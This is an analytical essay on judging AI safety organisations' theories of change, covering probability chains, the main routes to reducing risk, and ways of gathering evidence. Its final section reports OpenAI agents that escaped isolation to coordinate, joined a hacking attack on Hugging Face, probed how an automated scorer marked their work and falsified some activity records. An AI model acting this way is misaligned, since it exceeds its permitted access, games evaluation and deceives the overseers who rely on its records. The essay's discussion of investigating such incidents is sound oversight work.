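A microdoom is a one-in-a-million reduction in the probability of existential catastrophe, so 0.009 percentage points is 90 microdooms. This is the expected value of a 9% chance that the body gets a remedy adopted, which would be worth 0.1 percentage points (1,000 microdooms), and a 91% chance that it achieves nothing by this route. The 90 does not subtract what others would have done anyway or any harm the body might cause. It also depends heavily on the 0.1 points, the estimate with the least evidence behind it.

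Each probability is conditional on the steps before it. The 0.3 is the chance that a developer adopts a remedy once it has opened its files and investigators have found a cause. Using the rate at which developers take outside advice in general would wrongly treat access and adoption as independent. Suppose developers who admit investigators adopt 30% of sound remedies, those who refuse adopt 6%, and the two groups are equally common. The general rate is then 18%, and using it would cut the estimate from 90 microdooms to 54.

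The same mistake can make a plan look too good. Developers may be most willing to open their files when they expect the cause to be harmless. If investigators could find a hidden cause in 60% of all incidents but in only 20% of those they are allowed to see, the right figure is 30 microdooms. The developers who cooperate may also be least likely to cause the catastrophe, in which case 0.1 points is too high. Before estimating each step, an assessor should assume the earlier steps succeeded and identify the developer, incident and terms of access involved.

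### Faults in a published chain

The London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) is a shared office and research centre that opened in September 2023, with Apollo Research and BlueDot among its early tenants. Fox, Brozowski and colleagues later set out its theory of change. LISA would give researchers a good place to work, financial and administrative support, a recognised London centre, and training programmes. Within two years, its alumni would have moved into key positions in industry, academia and government, and its researchers would have found new lines of work that significantly improve people's ability to understand, control or align advanced AI.

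One commenter welcomed the project but had three concerns. The first was that theories of change usually show a route without showing who does what by when, and people tend to neglect them once written. The second was that the last stages of LISA's plan relied on a single channel. The third was that the plan was long, with many stages that could each cause delay, while AI was moving very fast. The commenter suggested a critical path plan of the kind NASA used for the Apollo programme, which shows which tasks must wait for others and the earliest date the work could finish.

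The criticism is somewhat harsh on a shared office. LISA supports many groups with different research agendas, so it can't name a single decision as easily as an incident investigator can. Fox and colleagues defended this variety as insurance, since nobody knows which agenda will work. But variety insures only against some of the research failing. If every group must eventually persuade the same few AI developers to change how they build models, a refusal by those developers could block them all.

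A proposal's list of risks can reveal whether its plan skips the steps between "publish research" and "risk falls". LISA's list covered researchers underperforming, failing to attract good researchers, and becoming redundant now that the British government had its own institute. It did not include the risk that developers would ignore good research. When a plan lists no risks between publication and safety, its founders probably haven't thought about how one would lead to the other.

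A reader can check for unnamed decision-makers by trying to replace words such as "policymakers" or "industry" with a job title. "Alumni in key positions" fails this test because it doesn't specify what those alumni would decide differently. Some groups can't pass it completely because they are preparing for a time when governments are much more willing to act, and they don't know who will be in power then. They can still name the office that would act and the document they would have ready for it.

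To check whether a chain depends on a single channel, the reader can cross out the main decision-maker and see whether any other route to lower risk remains. Suppose the incident body has a 0.2 chance of persuading the developer, and that when the developer declines, a regulator imposes the remedy one time in eight. The combined chance is the 0.3 in the table (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125). Without the regulator, the estimate falls from 90 microdooms to 60. A second channel may already exist. The Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Chair Testifies Before Senate Commerce Committee on DCA Crash Investigation* points out that federal agencies can carry out the NTSB's recommendations without waiting for Congress to pass a law.

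Missing dates are easy to spot, but a goal with a date can still be too vague to test. LISA gave itself two years to become "a premier AI safety research centre", and it is hard to imagine what would prove it hadn't. With a goal such as "ten residents who would otherwise have left the field are working on AI safety by March 2026", people could tell if it failed.

The hardest fault to detect in a chain is that the founders wrote it after choosing the activity. It usually helps to ask what else they considered doing about the same threat. If they can't name an alternative they rejected, the activity probably came first. LISA published its chain when the office was already running, though its founders may well have reasoned it through beforehand. A chain written afterwards can also be correct, but it is weaker evidence because the founders had every reason to look for steps that led to what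 they were already doing. These weaknesses didn't stop LISA from raising money. Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI* (2025) records a grant of about $1.65m in March 2025, when a funder could already judge the centre by its tenants.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

A funder who has learned to look for missing steps may ask for too many steps. Suppose an assessor splits each of the incident body's first three steps into four smaller ones, such as "the developer replies" and "its lawyers agree terms". If each of the twelve gets a seemingly reasonable probability of 0.7, the product is 1.4% and the body is worth 14 microdooms. At 0.9 each, the product is 28% and the body is worth 282. Few people can say whether the probability of a step like "its lawyers agree terms" is 0.7 or 0.9, yet the choice changes the estimate twentyfold.

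Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, named the pessimistic version the multiple-stage fallacy. Someone divides an outcome into many stages, hesitates to give any of them a very high probability, and ends up with a tiny total mostly because of that hesitation. Dividing a step into smaller ones shouldn't change the total. To keep the original 9%, the twelve small steps would have to average about 0.82, and some should be far higher. For example, once a developer has replied, agreed terms and handed over the first logs, the chance that it hands over the second batch may be 0.98.

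The fallacy also comes from treating a step as necessary when there is another way to reach the outcome. A developer's refusal to share its logs doesn't end an investigation if a whistleblower could supply them. Chains written as a single line tend to leave out such alternatives.

Some people deny that this is a fallacy, and they have a point, since multiplying is correct when each probability is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. Founders who like their own plans are probably more prone to the opposite error of not multiplying at all. Listing alternative routes can similarly mislead. If five loosely described routes each have a 30% chance, treating them as independent gives an 83% chance that at least one works, but the true figure is close to 30% if the same obstacle could block all five.

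Assessors can check their result by also estimating the whole chain directly, asking how many of ten similar bodies would get a remedy adopted. An assessor who answers "about three" but calculates 1.4% from the individual steps has made a mistake somewhere, and should look for the step that accounts for most of the gap. Three to six steps are usually enough. A step is worth splitting when its parts would fail for different reasons or when different people control them, as with access to evidence and permission to publish it.

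### When the first plan changes

Founders sometimes object that writing out a detailed plan wastes time, because successful organisations rarely follow their first one. They can point to METR, which is best known for testing what AI systems can do on their own. But in August 2026 it announced commitments of around $71m for a much wider range of work, including assessing risks, evaluating monitoring systems and investigating incidents.

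However, these examples come from organisations that survived. Coordinal changed its legal form and still closed, and people don't cite cases like that as proof that plans are useless. METR's wider work also arguably still serves its earlier purpose of finding out how dangerous AI systems are. An organisation can change its activities several times while the threat and the decision it hopes to influence stay the same.

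Funders seem to expect a new organisation's theory of change to be revised. Coefficient Giving tells founders that they will need a compelling one, but its smallest grants, of $200,000 to $2m, pay for 9 to 18 months of developing and testing an idea. A founder who has tried several ideas and found one that works can ask for more within three months. At that stage the chain is a set of guesses to check, and the founder should begin with whichever doubtful guess is easiest to test. For the incident body, that is whether developers will grant it access. Asking three developers for their terms takes a few weeks, and if all three refuse, there is no point in testing the later steps.

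Founders can also use the written chain to decide what to keep when a step fails. Suppose that by June 2027 no developer has agreed to open its files. That doesn't affect the scenario, the executive's decision or the investigators' skills, so the founders need only another source of evidence. A bill that Senator Edward Markey introduced in September 2026 could provide one. It would create a five-member federal board to investigate major cybersecurity incidents and publish its findings. The board could subpoena evidence, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*. If Congress passes the bill, the founders could offer the board their investigators, and access to the evidence would no longer depend on a developer's consent.

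## The main routes by which organisations claim to reduce risk

The incident body's plan needs one executive to change how a company trains its models. Other organisations can be grouped by whose decisions they want to change, which gives five main routes. Researchers hope AI developers will adopt their methods. Evaluators and investigators expect developers or regulators to act on their findings. Advocates try to persuade legislators, directly or through the public. Training programmes supply staff to the other organisations. Builders of defences assume that dangerous AI systems may arrive anyway, and try to limit the damage.

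### Research that AI developers adopt

Coefficient Giving backed this route with its largest AI safety grant so far, committing $160m in July 2026 to Resolution, a nonprofit that had launched a month earlier under the name Sequent. That is around four times what Elon Musk gave OpenAI when it started as a nonprofit, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026). According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108m is guaranteed and the other $52m depends on how well the organisation hires and how much computing it needs. The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation.

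Geoffrey Irving, who leads Resolution's research, was chief scientist of the British government's AI Security Institute and earlier worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. His co-founders come from the institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, a group that studies the mathematics of how neural networks learn. The founders want better reasons to believe that a model that behaves well in tests will also behave well in situations nobody can test. One such reason would be a proof that a training method reduces the chance of unsafe behaviour to a tolerable level, given enough data and training time. Resolution's researchers would prove this under simplifying assumptions, then try to bring real training as close to those assumptions as they can. They don't expect to prove it for real neural networks.

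Irving gave 80,000 Hours an example of a problem his team would work on. Developers plan to have AI systems help people supervise stronger AI systems, and one way is to have two models debate in front of a human judge. At OpenAI, Beth Barnes tested the idea with human debaters, who argued over physics problems that the judge hadn't seen. A dishonest debater could win with a long, complicated argument that sounded right but contained a flaw neither debater could find. Irving says nobody has a good solution. His team would show, on paper or in a small experiment, which training methods fail because of this problem and which still work. The developers would then try the working method on their own models.

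This chain depends most on developers adopting the work. Resolution concedes that no nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet affected how developers train their most advanced models. Irving's team won't be able to see much of each developer's system, so he expects to offer developers a direction rather than a finished product. A company in a race also has little reason to adopt a method that delays it by months or makes its model less useful. Joining a developer would have solved some of these problems by giving the founders access to its models and letting them see how it trains them. They stayed outside partly because they think safety teams at the companies have settled on too few approaches. They also want to be free to raise the alarm if they find only obstacles. This gives them a second way to have an effect, because strong evidence that alignment is hard could persuade companies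 or governments to slow down.

Resolution's other bet is on automation, with plans for only 40 to 80 staff within two years and heavy spending on AI systems that do research. Its founders argue that theory makes this safer because each result must pass both a mathematical and an experimental check. If each check misses one false result in ten and their errors are independent, only one false result in a hundred passes both, but the figure is close to one in ten if a shared misconception causes both to miss the same errors.

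Some of the best criticism of this bet comes from people making it. Irving and Jacob Pfau, another of the founders, co-wrote *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), which argues that even AIs with no hidden motives could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment when doing alignment research. Much of this research consists of judgement calls that people systematically get wrong, such as how far a result on today's models applies to future ones. Training an AI on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. The AI may also make strange mistakes, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so tipping off the model it is testing. Since copies of one model share their training, a thousand of its studies may contain the same mistake. In most sciences later work would expose the error, but here a developer might release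 a dangerous system first.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) gives the optimists some support. It covers ten known failures, with a comparison group of 28 people, each with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety. But it includes only failures that public benchmarks or automated auditing tools can measure, and it doesn't test whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks. It therefore provides little evidence about the judgement calls that worry Bowkis and colleagues. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* suggests that commercial pressure will help, since companies that want to automate other valuable work must also learn to check what their AI systems produce. The solutions might still come too late, and alignment research may be harder to check than most other work.

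### Outside evaluation and investigation

Evaluators test a company's models, auditors check its safety claims, and investigators find out why something went wrong. If they discover a danger, the developer fixes it or delays the release, or somebody with power over the developer forces it to. Supporters of using outsiders argue that they have less to lose by reporting unwelcome findings and can compare several companies. METR uses this argument to call for independent investigations of serious incidents.

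The route works only if a bad result changes somebody's decision and people don't trust a good result more than they should. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer's own precautions would stop 25 of every 100 dangerous models. An outside group then begins testing the models, and the developer holds back half of those that fail, keeps its precautions for the other half, and drops them for models that pass. If 80 of the 100 dangerous models fail the test, the developer stops 50, 40 because of the test and 10 through its precautions. If only 20 fail, it stops 12 or 13, about half of the 25 it would have stopped without the test.

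The strength of the test is hard to establish because, as Bowkis and colleagues point out, nobody can safely give an advanced AI a real chance to cause a catastrophe and watch what it does. Researchers have to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty or measurements of a model's internal activity, and judge how much these reveal. This problem affects both human and automated evaluators.

An evaluator can help reduce risk without certifying that a model is safe. One clear failure can be enough to justify a delay, and finding one is easier than proving that none exist. Incident investigators have a further advantage because they start from something that actually happened. To have much effect, both evaluators and investigators need a developer or regulator who will respond to their findings.

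### Policy drafting, advocacy and protest

A law can bind developers who would ignore advice. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), an American advocacy group, took this route most directly. Jason Green-Lowe, its executive director, described its mission as convincing Congress to pass strong AI safety legislation. CAIP chose Congress because Congress can overrule very rich companies and its decisions tend to last.

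CAIP's main claim was that good proposals already existed but were "orphaned", meaning that researchers published them and then nobody turned them into bills or took them to legislators. By CAIP's count, American AI governance had at least three researchers for every advocate. Green-Lowe estimated that an average congressional staffer has 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI, which isn't enough to turn a research paper into law.

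One of the eleven orphaned proposals CAIP listed was a windfall clause, by which AI companies would promise in advance to share most of their profits from transformative AI with the rest of humanity. GovAI, a research institute, proposed it in 2020 and suggested a scale of brackets. Five years later, CAIP knew of nobody who had drafted the clause for a company's charter. Drafting can also expose problems that research misses. When CAIP wrote its own model bill, people kept asking which department would run the new regulator. Its staff talked to employees of NIST, the federal standards agency, and learned that NIST didn't want to enforce anything. They concluded that the Commerce Department would need a new office.

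One reply is that there should be far more proposals than drafts. A few policies probably account for most of the possible benefit, and some that look good at first would do harm, so it makes sense to discard many ideas before anyone spends time drafting them. This answers the complaint about the ratio of researchers to advocates well, but it doesn't help much with the eleven proposals that nobody drafted, because CAIP's case holds if even two or three of them deserved a draft.

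CAIP closed in 2025 when its money ran out. *And the need for more AIS advocacy work*, by a former CAIP staff member, reports 406 meetings with congressional staffers in two years and three occasions when an office accepted CAIP's edits to a draft bill. One of these edits gave a safety office more powers. The group's last newsletter, *AI Policy Weekly #77* (Kraus), lists eight bills that CAIP had endorsed and Congress had not passed. So a small new group could get meetings with congressional staffers and improve the text of bills. The eight unpassed bills are weak evidence against this route, because two years is a short time in Congress.

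According to the former staff member, CAIP closed partly because it hired too fast, lacked technical expertise and had internal disagreements about direction, and because two members of the founding team left early. The staff member adds that funders held advocacy to a higher standard than research, and that less than 3% of AI safety funding went to advocacy. Funders have reason to be cautious, because failed advocacy can turn AI safety into a partisan issue or lock in a bad law, whereas failed research usually just wastes money. *And the need for more AIS advocacy work* accepts this, but replies that AI is becoming a political issue whether or not careful advocates take part.

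Additional advocates won't necessarily support the same law. In 2026 Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte published a draft of nearly 300 pages, the Great American AI Act. It would have turned the strongest state rules on advanced AI into federal law and funded the government's AI testing centre. In exchange, it would have overridden many state laws on AI development, a change the industry had long wanted. Prominent safety groups rejected it, and one ran advertisements against Trahan. In *The Flood*, Leicht, who admits he liked the draft, argues that the movement has committed itself too heavily to a single political bet that blocking this deal will lead to a better one. He also warns more generally that large sums from newly rich AI employees, spent through a handful of groups, could provoke a backlash. By this account, the movement is now short of advocates who would make a different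 bet, rather than of advocates in general.

Grassroots groups try to make politicians want to act. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful AI, argues that expert proposals are more likely to succeed with a social movement behind them. Rob Wiblin (2026) writes in *Feel powerless about AI risk?* that large majorities in America, Europe and Australia already think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but few of these people treat it as one of their most important issues. If they did, and governments knew it, he argues, politicians would fear being blamed for a disaster they had been warned about. He thinks the American government could easily stop a race to superintelligence if that were its top priority, because the race depends on a few thousand experts and on chips that are very hard to make.

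In *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, a post from late November, Gates (2026) calls grassroots advocacy arguably the most underfunded area in AI safety for its urgency and potential, and asks for money within weeks. Vael Gates founded a grassroots group, Humans in Control, and the groups themselves wrote most of the post's descriptions, which nobody checked independently. Still, restrictions on giving could plausibly explain a funding gap, whatever the groups' merit. American groups that lobby without limits usually register as 501(c)(4) organisations, whose donors get no tax deduction, and foundations and corporate matching schemes often can't give to them. *And the need for more AIS advocacy work* estimates that such rules close off about 38% of American giving. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451* notes that some partisan organisations and candidates also need small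 donors because they can't take certain kinds of institutional money.

More money might not produce a mass movement. *One year of PauseAI UK* describes a scenario in which protests double in size every seven months and lead to a march of a million people in Westminster. A commenter calculated that 300 protesters in early 2026 would become about 10,000 by February 2029, a hundredth of the number needed, and would not reach a million until around the start of 2033. A frightening incident could speed up that growth. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute is collecting pledges for a march on Washington that will go ahead only if 100,000 people sign, so that nobody has to march alone.

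The movement also has trouble with its own members. PauseAI's global and American organisations have split acrimoniously, according to Astral Codex Ten. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a San Francisco protest in March 2026 that drew a couple of hundred people at most, nearly all white and mostly men. The next month somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house. Police arrested a man who had reportedly posted in PauseAI's online forum, and PauseAI condemned the attack. A movement has little control over who joins it, so one person's violence could undo much of its work with legislators.

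### Training people and building the field

Training programmes look for able people, teach them about AI risk and help them find jobs. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, argues in *Field Building Projects* that the problem is too big for any single laboratory, so it offers courses, competitions and shared infrastructure that make the field easier to enter. Funding for this route has grown. Kairos, a group that builds training infrastructure, announced in September 2026 that it had raised $50m, in a post listed in *Building the field of AI safety*.

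A training programme reduces risk only through the work its alumni go on to do, so training more researchers won't help if their research never reaches developers. Alumni must also find useful jobs before it is too late. MATS alumni have a high rate of employment, but that rate depends on employers having the money to hire them.

An AI safety course in Beijing might teach as well as one in London and still have little effect, because its graduates would have to find other careers. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* reports that many talented people in Beijing would have loved to work on AI safety full-time, but the country had only a handful of positions outside poorly funded doctoral programmes. China has 539 billionaires but almost no money for independent safety groups, partly because a 2016 law requires charities to work under the leadership of the Communist Party.

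Even where jobs exist, employers may not want the people the programmes train. Resolution, which is about to become one of the field's larger employers, doesn't plan to hire people who still need a lot of mentoring. Its founders worry that this will harm younger researchers, whose new ideas would be worth more if AI could do the routine work. Programmes have also favoured research over advocacy. In 2025 there were more than ten fellowships for AI safety researchers and none that led directly into advocacy, according to *And the need for more AIS advocacy work*. If CAIP was right about orphaned policies, research already had more people than advocacy, and the fellowships were adding to the imbalance.

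Recruiting experts from other fields shortens the delay. Jacob Tsimerman, who holds a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, is starting an institute with a target of 10 to 30 mathematicians by January 2027 and 30 to 100 by September 2027. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* says it approved $10m for the institute 12 days after the first conversation. These recruits already know how to do research, but they will have to learn which questions matter for safety, and their seniority doesn't guarantee that they will.

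### Defensive technology and social resilience

The fifth route is to prepare society to withstand dangerous AI systems, on the assumption that the first four won't prevent them all or make them all safe. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders for sequences that could be used to make a pathogen. Engineers can secure the software that hospitals and power grids run on. Other projects would help people check facts, or plan how a government could quickly spend $10bn on safety.

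Coefficient Giving argues that transformative AI may arrive soon and that the world isn't ready. Its biosecurity grants rose from $30m in 2024 to $65m in 2025, and had passed $150m by early September 2026. Much of this work would be worthwhile even if the fears about AI turned out to be wrong, because a natural pandemic would require the same defences. The work also doesn't require AI developers to cooperate or researchers to solve alignment.

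This approach does require defences to spread widely before attacks come, and to be hard to bypass. If nine in ten DNA suppliers screened their orders, most careless buyers would be stopped, but a determined one would look for a supplier that didn't screen. Closing that gap may take a law, so defenders may still need Congress to act. The Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act, which would improve screening standards, was one of the eight bills on CAIP's list.

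The strongest doubts come from people who expect superintelligence to be hostile or indifferent by default. An AI far cleverer than its opponents could find any weakness they had left, so blocking a few known paths would only delay it. People more worried about terrorists using ordinary AI models need not accept this objection, because a human group with limited time and skill may give up if its first two plans fail.

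### Guarding, robustness and facilitating

The 2025 Manifund typology divides AI safety organisations into three groups. "Guarding" organisations develop checks so that companies can build or release models only when it is safe. "Robustness" organisations make AI systems safer, which helps the systems pass such checks or behave well where no checks exist. "Facilitating" organisations help the other two groups. The typology grew out of about 20 hours' work on whether anyone could compare AI safety charities by cost-effectiveness, as GiveWell does in global health.

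This puts auditors and advocates in the same group, although one may employ engineers and the other lobbyists. They belong together because they depend on each other. An audit has more effect when a law attaches consequences to it, and a law that requires safety tests needs somebody who can run them. Guarding and robustness also complement each other. A strict check amounts to a ban if nobody knows how to make a powerful model safe, and a developer has less reason to use a safer but more expensive method if nobody checks.

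Some organisations fit several categories, and defensive technology fits none of them well, since it protects people without checking or changing the AI. The typology also usefully distinguishes plans meant to work for superintelligent systems from those meant only for models like today's, since protection for one may not carry over to the other.

The same exercise found 13 nonprofits that worked on making superintelligence safe, six of which were publicly seeking donations, but it failed to produce a ranking of those six. A funder can use the categories to decide which similar organisations to compare, but needs other evidence to choose between them. The list also became outdated quickly. Of the organisations on it, Coordinal has closed, and several leaders of Timaeus have since helped to found Resolution.

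### How beliefs about AI change the order

People who agree about how competent every organisation is can still rank the routes in opposite orders, because they disagree about AI or politics. The table shows how these disagreements usually change the ranking.

| If someone believes that | These routes look better | These look worse |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence is two or three years away | Campaigns for a slowdown; research by established experts | Training beginners; laws that take years |
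| It is fifteen years away | Training; theory; new institutions | Emergency campaigns |
| Alignment is very hard | Slowdown campaigns; theory; tests that can block a release | Fixes for today's models; most defences |
| Alignment is ordinary engineering | Applied research; defences against misuse | Theory; slowdown campaigns |
| Governments will act after a serious scare | Drafting laws in advance; incident investigation | Relying on developers' goodwill |
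| Governments won't act | Research that developers adopt by choice; defences that people can buy | Drafting laws; audits with no power behind them |

The effect of timelines is the easiest to calculate. To use invented figures, suppose that with unlimited time a training programme would do 1.5 times as much good as an advocacy group, whose full value we count as 1. The trainees need three years before their work matters, the advocates need one, and work that comes after dangerous systems arrive is worth nothing. A pessimist who sees a 60% chance of such systems within three years and a 20% chance within one would value the programme at 0.6 (1.5 × 0.4) and the advocates at 0.8. An optimist who puts those chances at 15% and 5% would value them at about 1.28 and 0.95, which reverses the order. A funder can choose between the two organisations without settling the argument about timelines, because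 the training programme is the better choice unless the pessimist is more than about 62% likely to be right.

People's views on how hard alignment is seem to change slowly. Irving told 80,000 Hours that he and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, were already arguing about it at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019. Amodei thought that good behaviour trained into a model would carry over when the model was made bigger. Irving distrusts this partly because of Sparrow, a DeepMind model he worked on around 2022. Sparrow had learned to avoid racist remarks when answering factual questions, but after his team trained it on poetry, it would readily write racist poems. Someone who shares Amodei's view could reply that Sparrow was weak and that stronger models generalise better. Irving agrees that they probably do, but thinks developers rely on this too much. If Amodei is right, the companies' present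 methods may be nearly enough and spending $160m on new theory would achieve little, but if Irving is right, those methods could fail just where nobody can check them.

Opinions about governments are changing faster. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* reports a sudden rise in political attention after the Hugging Face hack. Nate Soares, who had struggled to interest lawmakers in extinction risk, went to Washington to meet one representative, and about six came with questions. The pollster David Shor found that AI's importance to voters had risen as much in one week as in the previous year, though it still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues. This is roughly the gap Wiblin describes between thinking AI is dangerous and voting on it.

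Advocacy can be worthwhile even for someone with a low opinion of governments, because its value depends on how much an organisation could change the chance that they act. Raising that chance from 5% to 10% is worth as much as raising it from 50% to 55%, and may be easier if hardly anyone is trying. Beliefs about governments also interact with beliefs about timelines and alignment. Someone who expects superintelligence within three years and thinks alignment is very hard will find most other routes too slow, and may back protest groups despite giving them poor odds. Irving comes close to this position, although he runs a research organisation. He says the right time to slow down is now, and that the agreement of fewer than ten people might be enough to do it.

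Large funders can plan for more than one set of beliefs. Coefficient Giving has a team that plans only for the possibility that transformative AI arrives within a few years, while its other teams spread their grants across different timelines. A new organisation usually has one plan, so it can't hedge like this. Its founders can at least say which of these beliefs their plan depends on, so that a funder who rejects the proposal knows whether they disagree about the organisation or about AI.

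## Gathering evidence for and against each step

A funder can check whether developers gave an organisation's staff access, whether anyone used what the staff produced, and whether somebody then made a different decision. The case for an organisation rests on these intermediate events and on how similar efforts have fared, because the funder has to decide before knowing when superintelligence will arrive.

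A hypothetical group designs a test of whether an AI model could help someone make a dangerous pathogen. The table ranks the evidence the group might offer, from strongest to weakest.

| Evidence | Example | How far it should move a judge |
|---|---|---|
| A changed decision | A developer postpones a release because its model did badly on the test | A long way, if the test was really the reason |
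| Comparison with similar efforts | Developers adopted two of the last ten tests that outsiders offered them | A long way before launch, less as the group builds its own record |
| Uptake by a named decision-maker | The developer's head of safety runs the test on every new model | Some way, because she may ignore the results |
| Outputs | The group publishes the test | Hardly at all |

Outputs are the weakest evidence because the organisation controls them. Any competent team with a grant can publish a test, whether or not anybody needs one. A missing output is more informative, since a team that has produced nothing after eighteen months probably has a problem that will affect the later steps too. Uptake counts for more when the proposal names the person using the output, because "several developers use our test" could mean that a few junior researchers downloaded it. A changed decision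 counts for most when the decision-maker gave up money or time to make it.

### What randomised trials can test

Random assignment is the most reliable way to show that one thing caused another, and it would work for some steps. A training programme with more suitable applicants than places could choose among them by lottery, then compare the careers of those who got in and those who didn't. An advocacy group could show its message to a random half of a survey sample, then compare the two halves' opinions.

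Suppose 40% of suitable applicants would work in AI safety without the programme. At the usual threshold for statistical significance, a trial would need about 95 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase to 60%, and about 385 in each to have the same chance of detecting an increase to 50%. MATS admits around 120 fellows per cohort, so it could detect the larger effect with one cohort but would need three or four to detect the smaller one. Messages are easier to test because survey respondents are cheap to recruit. But an opinion someone gives five minutes after reading an argument may not last until an election, and a message trial wouldn't show whether legislators respond to such opinions.

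No trial can test the whole chain, partly because there are too few developers. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. If an evaluator picked two of those four at random to work with, and two of the four were going to adopt a safer training method anyway, there would be a one-in-six chance that they were the two it had picked. The evaluator would then look like a complete success. Developers also copy one another, so the two left out would soon be affected too. Nor could a trial compare how often catastrophe happens with and without the evaluator's work, because there is only one world to observe.

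### Process tracing

To explain a single decision, an evaluator can use process tracing, which tests a causal claim about one case by looking for the evidence that the claim and its rivals would each leave. *Straws-in-the-wind, Hoops and Smoking Guns* (Punton and Welle, 2015) draws on two early uses in international development. One examined Oxfam's contribution to universal health care in Ghana, and the other whether an index of governments' commitment to fighting hunger had changed policy in Tanzania. Evaluators could not observe what would have happened in Ghana without the campaign or in Tanzania without the index.

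The evaluator writes down the causal pathway, works out what evidence would test it, and then collects that evidence. Training slides from BetterEvaluation (2024) list other things that might have produced the same change, such as an election, a new minister, an economic downturn or another charity's programme. For an AI evaluator, the list might include a new law, a scandal, a threatened lawsuit and a new head of safety.

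Suppose the claim is that an evaluator's results caused a developer to delay a release. A hoop test is one that a true claim must pass. This claim fails if the developer had already postponed the release before it received the results. Passing is only weak evidence for the claim, because the developer could have received the results and postponed for some other reason. A smoking gun is evidence that would be very surprising unless the claim were true, such as an internal memo that gives the results as the reason for the delay. Failing to find such a memo does little to weaken the claim, since people often don't write their reasons down.

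Some invented numbers illustrate how unequal these tests are. Suppose a judge starts out thinking it 50% likely that the evaluator caused the delay. If it did, there is a 95% chance that the developer saw the results before deciding, and if it didn't, the chance is still 60%. Learning that the developer saw them in time raises the judge's estimate only to 61%, but learning that it didn't lowers the estimate to 11%. Now suppose the judge starts again from 50%, and a memo would turn up 20% of the time if the evaluator caused the delay and 1% of the time if it didn't. Finding the memo raises the estimate to 95%, and failing to find it lowers the estimate only to 45%.

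A doubly definitive test confirms one explanation and rules out the rest, but BetterEvaluation warns that evaluators rarely have evidence that good. Choosing the tests in advance helps, because someone who picks them after seeing the evidence can call almost anything a smoking gun. Failing to find the memo is weak evidence that it doesn't exist unless somebody looked where it would be, and outsiders can seldom read a company's internal messages.

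### Has METR changed what developers do?

METR has tested models for Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers for years, so it has a record to examine. The earliest evidence concerns frontier safety policies, in which a developer sets out the dangerous abilities it will test for and the safeguards it will add if it finds them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023 and credited METR, then called ARC Evals, with originating the approach. Companies don't often credit others for their own policies, so this is strong evidence that METR influenced Anthropic's. Other developers followed, but METR's influence on them is less certain. They may have been copying Anthropic or keeping a promise to governments, since sixteen companies pledged at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish such policies.

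It is harder to show that the policies changed anyone's decisions. In the first version of its policy, Anthropic promised to define each level of danger, including its warning signs, by the time it reached the level below. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that in May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with third-level protections, without having set out the detailed warning signs it had promised for the fourth level. A spokesperson said the 2023 policy was outdated and pointed to a revision from October 2024. The third version, from 2026, is looser still, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* treats it as a plan the company can change at any time. In Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), the head of SaferAI, a French nonprofit that scored developers' policies against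 65 criteria, said that at first the companies hadn't even written their plans down. He thought many were still far from adequate.

Developers sometimes give up money for safety. In a reply to a critic, reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Dario Amodei says that Anthropic had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 but didn't make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. He thinks this probably lost the company much of its lead. This is the kind of sacrifice a judge should look for, but Amodei doesn't attribute the decision to METR, and Anthropic's leaders could have made it without any outside evaluator.

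The investigation into OpenAI's agents tests whether outsiders can add to what a developer finds by itself. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The agents seemed to be trying more to learn how an automated scorer would mark their work than to steal the answers. They also falsified parts of about 7% of the activity records the investigators evaluated, though only on a small scale. People had previously thought that one or two agents carried out the attack, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

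Some of that knowledge came from OpenAI itself. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had disclosed the agents' message board at a security conference on 5 August, three weeks before the investigators published. OpenAI also released its own, fuller account on the same day as theirs. But the company only learned of the breach a week after it happened, which was a good reason not to rely on its own view of events.

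The changes OpenAI made afterwards are encouraging, but they are hard to credit to METR and Redwood. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face*, OpenAI isolated its riskier research more strictly, restricted internet access, expanded its monitoring of models' written reasoning and began changing its training so that agents stop when a task is broken. If the investigators caused these changes, OpenAI must have heard from them before deciding to make them. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI says that their assessment informed its own analysis, which is some evidence that it used their work. But Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) shows that by 6 August OpenAI was already slowing research to improve security and watching its agents more closely. The investigators' published report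 can't have caused that. They might have had some influence in private, although OpenAI's planned fixes were outside their remit.

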